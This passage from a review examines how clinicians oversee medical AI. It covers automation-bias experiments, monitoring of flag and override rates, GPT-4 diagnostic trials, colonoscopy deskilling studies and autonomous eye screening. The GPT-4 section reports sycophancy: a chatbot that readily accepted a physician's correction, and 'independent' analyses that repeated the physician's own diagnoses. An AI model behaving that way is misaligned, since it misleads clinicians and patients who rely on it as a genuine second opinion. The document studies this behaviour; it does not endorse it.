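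The labels had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100, and the correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment and label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
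|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, "lowly sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "lowly sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

By following the labels, the doctors also limited what they could learn. They could discover that the drug was useless only by seeing what happened without it, and in the second experiment they left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. A doctor who counted recoveries after treatment, without allowing for how many patients she had treated, would also have counted more recoveries in that group and concluded that the label was correct. The doctors had better evidence for the "lowly sensitive" patients, because they treated about 11 and left 19 untreated, and the two sets recovered equally often. Yet the average rating for this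 group was still 47.

The AI did not cause all of this. People tend to credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, and the doctors might well have believed in this one without any labels. The labels explain the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients, but the experiments had no condition in which a human expert supplied the labels, so they can't show whether a human's labels would have had the same effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment, in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

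Vinas and colleagues also consider the possibility that the doctors deferred to the AI sensibly. Medicine trains doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing about the disease or whether the AI had been validated. That could justify many of the treatment decisions. The ratings are harder to justify, because the doctors were judging what the drug had done for patients whose recoveries they had just watched.

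### What shows up across many cases

Clinicians see a tool's alerts one patient at a time, so they can miss a failure that only shows up over hundreds of patients. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), was in use at hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*.

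Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers to share responsibility for finding malfunctions, using software that tracks changes across patients. The simplest number to track is the flag rate, the share of cases that the AI flags as abnormal, because it can be calculated without waiting for diagnoses. British researchers who ran Google's mammography software silently at 12 sites used this rate to discover that the software's threshold was wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that after about two weeks the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one of the two screening services, where the first human reader recalled 3.8%. Someone reading 20 mammograms would have seen about two flags where she might have expected one, a difference too small to make her suspect a problem.

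But a tool's flag rate can look normal while the tool is failing. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI called six in ten recordings abnormal in the first block, then seven, six and five in the later blocks. Its accuracy fell from 90% to zero, but its flag rate changed little because false alarms replaced the murmurs it missed. In the last block, it flagged the right number of recordings, but all of them were of normal hearts.

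An overall rate can also hide a problem in one group of patients or on one machine. In the same British study, the software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of mammography machine and 6.3% of those imaged on the older model from the same manufacturer. Only about one in 18 of these women were imaged on the newer model, so the combined rate was about 6.6%, which would not have raised concern. Hospitals therefore need separate rates for each machine and patient group, although small groups take a long time to assess. The researchers estimate that comparing the software's sensitivity with a human reader's requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, but two months at both services produced 73 in total.

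Override rates would have exposed the failing heart-sound AI. Participants departed from its recommendation in 58% of cases in the last block, up from between 9% and 29% in the first, a range derived from the limits on *f* and *c*. Ten recordings from one physician are too few to show such a change reliably, but ten from each of 48 physicians are plenty. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes tracking overrides and disagreements as a safety indicator, but notes that nobody has yet validated the idea.

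Override rates are a flawed measure of an AI's performance because they depend on reviewers' vigilance. If clinicians come to accept nearly everything, as may have happened with the blood-clot software whose rejected alerts fell from 30% to 12%, the rate will fall and the tool will seem to be improving. The answers clinicians give before seeing the AI's are a better signal. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI-second group's initial answers disagreed with the AI more often than its final answers did, because participants had not yet deferred to it. So a hospital might want to use AI-second on some cases even if it doesn't improve decisions, as long as someone records the first answers and compares them with the AI's.

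These rates don't show who is right when clinicians and the AI disagree, or reveal errors that both make. Someone has to check a sample of cases, including ones the AI cleared, against a reliable diagnosis. The hospital is best placed to do this because it has the later test results and knows when it replaced a scanner. A developer that receives the same figures from many hospitals can more easily tell whether the problem is in the software or in one hospital's equipment.

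## Language models in diagnosis: workflow, training and patient outcomes

The heart-sound AI gave each recording one of two labels, whereas a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, produces text. A physician who describes a patient to it can get a list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for each and a plan of tests. This gives her more to check than a label does, but also more that might persuade her. Because she decides what to type, two physicians may get different advice about the same patient, as the Copenhagen operators did from S-Detect.

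### Two early trials of GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 25 of 50 US physicians access to OpenAI's GPT-4. All 50 could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

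The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8 points). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, using a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand. Its estimated lead over the unassisted physicians was 16 points, but the interval is wide (2 to 30 points) because GPT-4 completed the six cases only three times.

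GPT-4's score of 92% is the share of available points it earned, not the share of cases in which it named the right disease. Of the 19 points in the scoring scheme, 15 were for the list of diagnoses and the evidence, two for the final diagnosis and two for the next steps. A physician who named the right disease but wrote little about the alternatives lost points, while a language model can complete every section in seconds. Part of GPT-4's lead may therefore come from writing more complete answers.

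The group's second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), asked 92 physicians mainly what to do for a patient rather than what was wrong. When a scan happens to reveal a lung nodule, for example, the best plan depends partly on what the patient wants and whether they are likely to return for follow-up. The physicians received each of five cases in stages and could not change earlier answers. Those with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. In the trial's preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) explain that the scoring lists were as exhaustive as possible and had no pass mark, so low scores do not necessarily mean poor performance.

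The two trials' results are too imprecise to show that physicians use a language model better for management than for diagnosis. The estimated gain from GPT-4 was 2 points in the diagnosis trial and 6.5 in the management trial (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). If the true gains were equal, a gap this large would still arise by chance about one time in five.

The scoring may also have made it easier for physicians to gain from GPT-4 in the management trial than in the diagnosis trial. Wrong answers lost no points in the management trial, so a physician could add GPT-4's suggestions to her own without being penalized for bad ones. The score therefore reflected the errors that physicians corrected with GPT-4's help but hardly any of the correct decisions they spoiled. The diagnosis trial allowed only one final diagnosis, so a physician who took GPT-4's had to give up her own. Longer answers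 scored higher in the management trial, and adjusting for length reduced the gain from 6.5 points to 3.7.

The researchers also had the answers rated for possible harm. With GPT-4, 4.2% of answers had a high likelihood of harm and 8.5% a medium likelihood, compared with 2.9% and 11.4% without it. They conclude that the likelihood of harm differed little or not at all. The physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case, but the gain remained after the researchers adjusted for time.

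A much larger study of treatment planning shows that physicians don't always match the AI on management tasks. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues had 250 Chinese physicians write treatment strategies, some unaided, some with retrieved reference material and some with the AI system MedGPT Clinical Explorer. A panel of senior physicians had set out what a good strategy should contain for each of the 40 cases.

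| Task | Physicians unassisted | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, 92 physicians | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Lung-cancer strategy, 250 physicians | 53.4 | 66.3 | about 85 |

The AI's score of about 85 is inferred from its reported 19-point lead over the physicians who were using it. Length can't explain that lead, because the AI's strategies were shorter than the physicians'. Physicians given only reference material from the same knowledge base the AI used scored 61.1, so more than half of the gain over unaided work was available without the AI's strategy. The score measures how fully a physician wrote down what the panel wanted, not patient outcomes. Some of the authors work for Medlinker, a medical technology company.

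### A chatbot designed to disagree

The researchers who ran the first trial suspected afterwards that physicians had not known how to question GPT-4. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to solve that problem by writing instructions for GPT-4, without retraining it, to structure its conversation with the clinician. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case, and the system then produced a table showing which diagnoses came from the clinician, the AI or both, with a short critique of each. The clinician could argue with the system before submitting her answers.

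The trial tested 70 physicians using the same six cases and 19-point scheme as the 2024 diagnosis trial. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and saw its analysis before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered with ordinary resources, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised those answers. Their initial answers served as the unassisted baseline.

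| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unassisted (AI-second group's initial answers) | 75% |
| AI-second | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better than the baseline. The 3-point difference between them was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. AI alone had the highest average, with a median of about 90%, but was not significantly ahead. Its scores came from only 30 outputs, and graders had to treat the first three of its seven suggested next steps as its best ones, although the system hadn't ranked them. The design brought physicians close to the AI's level, but there was no sign that physicians and the AI together did better than the AI alone.

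For the AI-second group, Everett and colleagues report how answers changed on the four points that would matter most to a patient, those for the final diagnosis and next steps. Scores rose in 52 cases, including eight where the physician went from no points to all four. They fell in 12 cases, all but one by a single point. The improvements clearly outweighed the harmful changes, and these four points account for almost half of the group's overall gain. But a fall in 8% of cases would matter if it also happened with real patients, and the trial doesn't show how serious those mistakes would have been.

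AI-first physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher than AI-second physicians on those four points. This is one of several secondary comparisons and is barely statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), so it needs to be replicated. It is consistent with the heart-sound experiment, where cognitive forcing, in this case committing to an answer first, also gave no protection. The result may also depend on the AI's accuracy. Physicians who anchor on an AI that scores 87% will usually benefit, but the trial included no deliberately wrong advice to test what happens when the AI is wrong.

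Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement since the 2024 trial to the collaborative design, since the AI alone scored about as well in both trials. Their trial can't establish this, because nobody in it used an ordinary chatbot. Their physicians were also more used to language models, with 39% using one at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. Before each session, a facilitator showed them how to paste the whole case into the system. A physician who gives the model every finding may get better advice than one who asks it a narrow question, regardless of the table the system then produces. Some of the AI-second group's improvement may also have come from looking at each case a second time. A fair test would compare four groups: a second look without AI, an ordinary chatbot, the same chatbot with the case already pasted in, and the full system.

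The system also did not always work as designed. In 10% of AI-second cases, it left out the joint analysis. In one AI-first case, it stated that the patient had a fever when the temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The physician corrected the chatbot, and it immediately agreed. Such ready agreement makes the chatbot a poor check on a physician who is wrong.

### When the AI has already read the clinician's answer

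The AI-second design was meant to provide two independent opinions. Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but physicians pasted in the case and their answers together. A language model generates each word from all the text it has received, so the physician's answers could still influence its analysis despite the instruction.

To check whether being given physicians' diagnoses affected the AI's answers, the researchers sampled 29 AI outputs from each group, all on two of the six cases, and compared them with the initial diagnoses of AI-second physicians. The AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses in 48% of outputs when it had been given them, and in 3% (one of 29) when it had not. The corresponding figures for next steps were 52% and 24%.

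This matters because the table of agreements and disagreements is only useful if agreement is evidence that a diagnosis is right. Suppose a physician suspects a rare infection and the AI lists it too. If the AI worked from the case alone, its agreement should make her more confident. If it listed the infection because she had typed it, she has learned almost nothing but will probably feel reassured. She then counts her own guess twice, a form of the double-counting that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists.

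The two groups' scores don't show how much this hurt performance, since AI-second physicians still improved. The AI offered five diagnoses, so it could repeat the physician's three and still add two. Everett and colleagues link the behaviour to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. This tendency may arise because developers train the models on human ratings that favour agreeable answers.

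A stricter separation should be easy to build. After the physician records her answer, the software could send the model only the case, store the model's answer, and then compare the two answers in a second request. Everett and colleagues' results don't show whether this would improve decisions, but it would at least make disagreement between the physician and the model informative, which a hospital needs if it wants to use AI-second answers to detect a failing tool.

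### Training physicians to expect errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint since published in the journal NEJM AI, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians who understand how language models fail would resist bad advice from one. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour programme in AI literacy. One group received a language model's normal suggestions on six written cases. The other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six. Consulting the model was optional for both groups.

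The physicians who received the flawed suggestions reasoned less accurately, even though they had 20 hours of training and were free to ignore the advice. Because every participant had been trained, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done just as badly or much worse, so it isn't evidence that training is useless. The trial is also small. Its record, *Trust or Verify?*, lists an enrolment of 50, while the published account describes 44 participants.

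A related experiment, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), has the same gap. All 60 participants also had AI training, so the trial can show how access to a model affects trained physicians, but not the effect of the training itself.

To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to assign physicians to training or no training, and then give some of each group sound advice and others flawed advice. Both kinds of advice are necessary, because a course could simply make physicians more suspicious of everything. Suppose it raised the share of wrong outputs they correct by 20 percentage points, but also raised the share of correct outputs they wrongly override by 20 points. If half of the AI's outputs were wrong, as in three of Qazi's six cases, the two changes would cancel out. With a tool that is right 90% of the time,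 the course would lower joint accuracy by

$$0.9 \times 0.2 - 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.16$$

or 16 percentage points. A trial that tested only wrong advice would have called the same course a success.

Teaching physicians how a model works and why it makes mistakes may not help them recognise a particular mistake. The heart-sound experiment suggests that people have trouble noticing a failing tool unless they learn the right answers, so one alternative is practice on cases with planted errors and immediate feedback. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes teaching physicians to list their own diagnoses first, explicitly check every disagreement with the AI, and practise regularly without it. Nobody has yet evaluated whether these habits improve diagnosis when the AI is wrong.

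Another approach is to warn physicians on screen. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a trial in which physicians see a reminder of the model's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The reminder addresses how far to trust the model on average, and the colour is meant to show which cases need closer checking. But when the model is confident and wrong, the colour would be reassuring, and physicians might check the case less carefully than they would without the signal.

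### From written cases to patients

Written cases give the AI an advantage it lacks in a clinic, because a human has already interviewed and examined the patient and decided which findings belong in the summary. For this reason, Goh and colleagues caution against using their 92% to justify diagnosis without a physician. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary practice, in which an AI made suggestions during a simulated consultation while the physician was still asking questions. In that setting, a wrong suggestion could affect what the physician asks next, and therefore what information the physician and the AI have. The paper also reports signs of overreliance.

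In real clinics, AI may have little effect on decisions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomized trial that compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance. A classifier could not reliably tell the notes apart, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers take this as evidence that physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. The results are equally consistent with physicians having ignored those assessments, or with changes too subtle or too rare for the classifier to detect.

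The most direct attempts to link AI advice to patients' recovery come from primary care in Kenya. In 2025 Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI reported a study of AI Consult, a language-model tool that checks a clinician's decisions during a visit. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the clinician reviews the AI's output. A green signal means no concern, yellow marks a comment the clinician can choose to read, and red marks one she must read before continuing. She still makes the decision.

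The study covered almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who later reviewed patient records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. But the two groups' patients did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. The tool also prompted clinicians to complete their notes, so the reviewers may have counted some better documentation as better care. OpenAI had an interest in the result.

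A separate, later cluster-randomized trial assigned whole groups, rather than individual patients, to have AI support or not. According to reports in 2026, AI support improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. In both studies, clinicians therefore seem to have made better decisions, but neither study has clearly shown that patients recovered more often.

AI can prevent many diagnostic errors but improve the outcomes of few patients. Take 1,000 patients in a primary-care clinic, 200 of whom would get a wrong diagnosis without AI, and suppose the AI prevents 40 of those errors. Many patients with the wrong diagnosis still receive suitable treatment, because different illnesses often call for the same advice or drug, so the correct diagnosis might change treatment for only 20 of the 40. Some of those 20 can't afford the new treatment or don't take it, which might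 leave ten who do. Most illnesses in primary care get better anyway, so perhaps only four of the ten would otherwise have stayed ill. If 40 of the 1,000 patients would have stayed ill without AI, using it would reduce that number to 36.

These numbers are invented, but they show how a 20% reduction in diagnostic errors can produce only a 10% reduction in treatment failures. A trial would need about 36,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 3.6% from one of 4.0%, even if it randomized patients individually. A cluster-randomized trial needs more, because patients at the same clinic share staff, drug supply and local infections, and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients. A trial may therefore find no significant difference even when there is a small but worthwhile benefit.

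Average patient outcomes may also stay the same because harm to some patients cancels the benefit to others. An AI may catch a missed pneumonia in one patient but prompt a clinician to give another an unnecessary drug that has side effects. Or the better decision may bring benefits other than faster recovery. When a clinician correctly diagnoses a viral infection and withholds antibiotics, the patient recovers at the same speed, but the bill is lower and there is less antibiotic resistance.

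To find out which of these explanations is right, researchers would have to record whether the diagnosis changed, whether the treatment changed with it, whether the patient received that treatment, and whether the patient recovered. They could also focus on patients for whom a mistake is most dangerous, such as infants with fever, because most people in a trial of all patients would recover whatever the clinician did.

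## Colonoscopy: whether regular AI use weakens the skill that oversight needs

Researchers have tried to measure in colonoscopy whether months of working with AI change how well clinicians work without it, which none of the studies discussed so far measured. In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then withdraws it slowly while looking for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer over the years, and the endoscopist usually removes them on the spot. AI software analyses the live video and marks possible polyps, but the endoscopist decides what each one is and whether to remove it.

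The usual measure of an endoscopist's quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Each additional percentage point is associated with about 3% fewer bowel cancers between examinations, according to research cited in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026).

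### The gain while the AI is on

Shinozaki and colleagues pooled 48 randomized trials with 38,986 patients and found that AI raised the detection rate by about 5 to 10 percentage points, depending on the product. They estimate that a clinic with a rate of 25% would reach 31.5% with Olympus's ENDO-AID. Among the multicentre trials alone, the gain remained statistically significant only for GI Genius.

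Endoscopists who already find many adenomas seem to gain less from AI. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, showed that detection was no worse with AI, but found an improvement only for tiny adenomas in one exploratory subgroup. The highly experienced German endoscopists in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* found no more adenomas with AI than without it.

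AI also leads endoscopists to remove 11% to 39% more harmless polyps, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. No randomized trial has yet shown that it reduces bowel cancer or deaths. A conference study reported by HMP Global Learning Network found about half as many cancers in the 6 to 36 months after colonoscopy in the AI era as before it, but it compared different years, so something other than AI may explain the difference.

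### Four Polish centres

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced the AI tool ENDO-AID as part of a trial that switched it on or off automatically according to the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used the days without AI to check whether the endoscopists' own performance had changed. They compared examinations from roughly three months before the introduction with unassisted examinations from roughly three months after it. They left out the first 100 after the introduction at each centre, while people got used to the tool. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

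They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The absolute fall is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the relative fall is

$$\frac{28.4 - 22.4}{28.4} \approx 0.21$$

or about a fifth. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. The adenomas that went missing were probably small, because endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

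On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, lower than the same endoscopists had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may therefore overstate AI's benefit, because the endoscopists who examine the control group are often already used to working with AI. If so, AI in Poland was partly making up for a loss of skill that it had caused. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, both rates would be lower, and the difference between 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it would be AI's ordinary benefit. That difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

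### What else changed that winter

All four centres introduced AI within three weeks of each other, so the study had no comparison group of endoscopists working without it. On 1 January 2022 Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Busier endoscopists may withdraw the camera faster and miss more, but the researchers had no data on withdrawal times to check this.

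The rise in workload is uncertain. Each centre contributed between 197 and 201 examinations to the first period, and such similar counts would be very unlikely if the researchers had included every eligible patient. Part of the increase may therefore come from how they collected the data.

The patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35% of patients in the first period and 40% in the second, and detection rates depend heavily on that reason. In the Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of those with symptoms. Given that gap, the Polish rate would fall by six points if the share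 of surveillance patients dropped by about 22 percentage points and the share with symptoms rose by the same amount. That would be a big shift, and the recorded share of surveillance patients rose slightly. Differences in the reasons for referral could therefore explain some of the fall, but probably not all of it.

The fall was also very uneven:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on days without it |
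|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if chance had raised those centres' autumn rates. Chance can explain why rates fell further at some centres than at others, but it is a poor explanation of the overall fall, because nobody chose the four centres for their good results that autumn.

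Among patients with at least one adenoma, endoscopists found an average of 1.91 adenomas before and 1.92 after, which slightly favours a change in the patients as the explanation. If endoscopists had begun to overlook individual adenomas, this average should have dropped too, whereas it could stay the same if fewer patients had any. The estimate is too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

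### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists before they had AI (GI Genius), while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, and the researchers measured the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
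| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The inexperienced group appears to have kept some of its gain only because its endoscopists with low rates did few examinations in the last phase, so the others counted for more. If each of the seven had repeated their first-phase rate, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%.

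This trial doesn't directly contradict the Polish study. It leaves out polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish endoscopists missed. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists also got no benefit from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is withdrawn. They measured performance after its withdrawal, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days.

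*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study, examined the same situation as the Polish one. One centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers followed detection for three years, using 4,712 matched colonoscopies. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, where endoscopists who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved and the others stayed about the same. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but notes that the result comes from a single centre and that developers of the AI were among the researchers. Ordinary learning over the three years could also have hidden a modest loss of skill. The editorial also says that the Polish fall was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, although everyone in that study was experienced.

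Neither study replicated the fall seen in Poland. If AI did cause it, reduced attention seems a more likely reason than lost ability, since doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget within three months what a polyp looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists became less focused and felt less responsible. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, though that doesn't show what happens when it is off.

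van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published reply, offer a kinder interpretation. Endoscopists may leave the spotting of polyps to the AI and spend their attention on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to remove. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that people need when the AI is absent or wrong. It is a reasonable hypothesis, but the Polish rate of 25.3% with AI gives no sign that the freed attention led to more adenomas being found.

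Budzyń and colleagues answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and they want randomized trials. Researchers could introduce AI at different centres at randomly chosen times, then compare unassisted examinations at centres that have it with those at centres that don't have it yet.

### What weaker skill would cost

A reviewer with weaker unassisted skill catches fewer of the AI's errors, which lowers *c* in the earlier formula. How much this matters depends on whether the AI is running. Shinozaki and colleagues cite research in which a second examination showed that the first had missed 26% of adenomas, so suppose an endoscopist working alone finds 74 out of 100. Suppose too that the AI marks 90 of them, that she accepts every correct mark, and that she is as good at finding the ten unmarked ones as any others. If her own skill then falls by 21%, the numbers change as follows:

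| Adenomas found, out of 100 | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fall in skill | 97 | 74 |
| After the fall in skill | 96 | 58 |

With the AI on, she finds between one and two fewer adenomas, and a hospital that checked only her assisted results would hardly notice. If the software fails or the hospital withdraws it, she misses 16 more than she used to. A hospital that relies on its staff to take over in those cases needs to know the figures in the right-hand column.

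The table assumes that she still shows the AI the same tissue. Software can't mark a polyp that never appears on the screen, so hurried or careless withdrawal makes the AI less accurate too, just as a badly placed probe did in Copenhagen. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter published alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, point out that current colonoscopy AI doesn't warn endoscopists when they have left part of the bowel unexposed or withdrawn too quickly. If endoscopists get worse at exposing the bowel or withdrawing slowly enough, detection will fall even with the AI on.

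### Trainees who learn with AI

An experienced endoscopist who has become inattentive may recover quickly, but a trainee who has always had AI may never have learned to search without it. An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI could hide this deficiency until the trainee has to work without it.

Trainees detect adenomas more often with AI. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, pooled five randomized trials with 3,158 patients and found a gain of 6.9 percentage points. They acknowledge that these results don't show whether learning with AI makes someone a better or worse endoscopist later, because the trials compared examinations with and without AI.

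The most direct evidence is encouraging but very thin. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) retrospectively compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with ENDO-AID with three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unassisted examinations after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained group also took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, which may be a good habit that the AI's frequent alerts encouraged, though withdrawal times were missing for 38% of examinations.

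The 6,000 patients make this result look more certain than it is, because the study compares only three trainees with three others. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If trainees' true rates have a standard deviation of six points, two randomly chosen groups of three would differ by at least five points about 30% of the time, even if AI had no effect on learning.

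### Practising without the AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov want sessions without AI for trainees, along with structured tests of competence. Neither letter cites a trial showing that these measures preserve skill.

The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that AI-off periods are enough to preserve skill. Nearly half of the examinations in its second period (648 of 1,382) were already done without AI, far more than most hospitals would schedule for practice. If AI caused the fall, it did so despite this unassisted work. Okumura's endoscopists also had AI in only half of their rooms, but showed no decline. Deliberate practice with feedback on missed polyps might help more than switching the software off, but that needs testing.

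Switching the AI off takes little or no extra time, but some patients lose its benefit. Based on Shinozaki and colleagues' estimate for ENDO-AID, a clinic with a 25% detection rate that did 1,000 examinations without the AI would miss adenomas in about 65 patients that the AI would have helped to find. If the clinic switched it off for only one examination in ten, it would miss them in six or seven patients per 1,000 examinations. Training on simulations avoids these misses but takes staff away from patients.

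A first look without AI is harder to arrange in colonoscopy than with a stored X-ray, which takes only reading time, because the endoscopist would have to inspect the bowel twice. In the German trial, withdrawal took a median of about seven and a half minutes, so a full second inspection would add roughly that much to each examination. Making a first judgment without AI did not protect physicians from the failing heart-sound AI, but it might still keep them in practice.

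Regular testing has a different problem. One endoscopist's detection rate is too noisy to show a decline. A hospital would need about 825 of her unassisted examinations before a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and 825 after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 before and 34 after. Someone who does 1,000 colonoscopies a year, a tenth of them without AI, would need more than eight years to complete the second set. Recorded videos with known polyps could test recognition much faster, and every endoscopist could take the same test. The videos wouldn't test how well an endoscopist handles the camera, so a supervisor would still have to watch some withdrawals.

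## Diabetic eye screening: what it costs to keep or remove the human reader

Some diabetic eye screening clinics let software decide alone who needs to see an eye specialist, whereas a person makes the final decision in colonoscopy and breast screening. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if nobody treats it in time. To screen for it, an operator photographs both retinas, a grader looks for signs of disease, and patients with enough signs go to a specialist. Software can do the grading, but someone still has to take the photographs and examine patients whose photographs are unusable.

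### A result without a human grader

In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, the first AI in any field of medicine that could give a diagnostic result without a clinician reading the images. The operator takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks their focus, exposure and field of view, and the operator sees within seconds whether they are good enough. Another checks for typical signs of damage, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and combines its findings into a single result: more than mild retinopathy detected, or not detected.

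The authorization rested largely on a trial reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten US primary care clinics. It compared IDx-DR's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which graded wider, three-dimensional photographs taken by certified photographers. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and it gave a usable result for 96.1% of patients. IDx-DR's manufacturer funded the trial.

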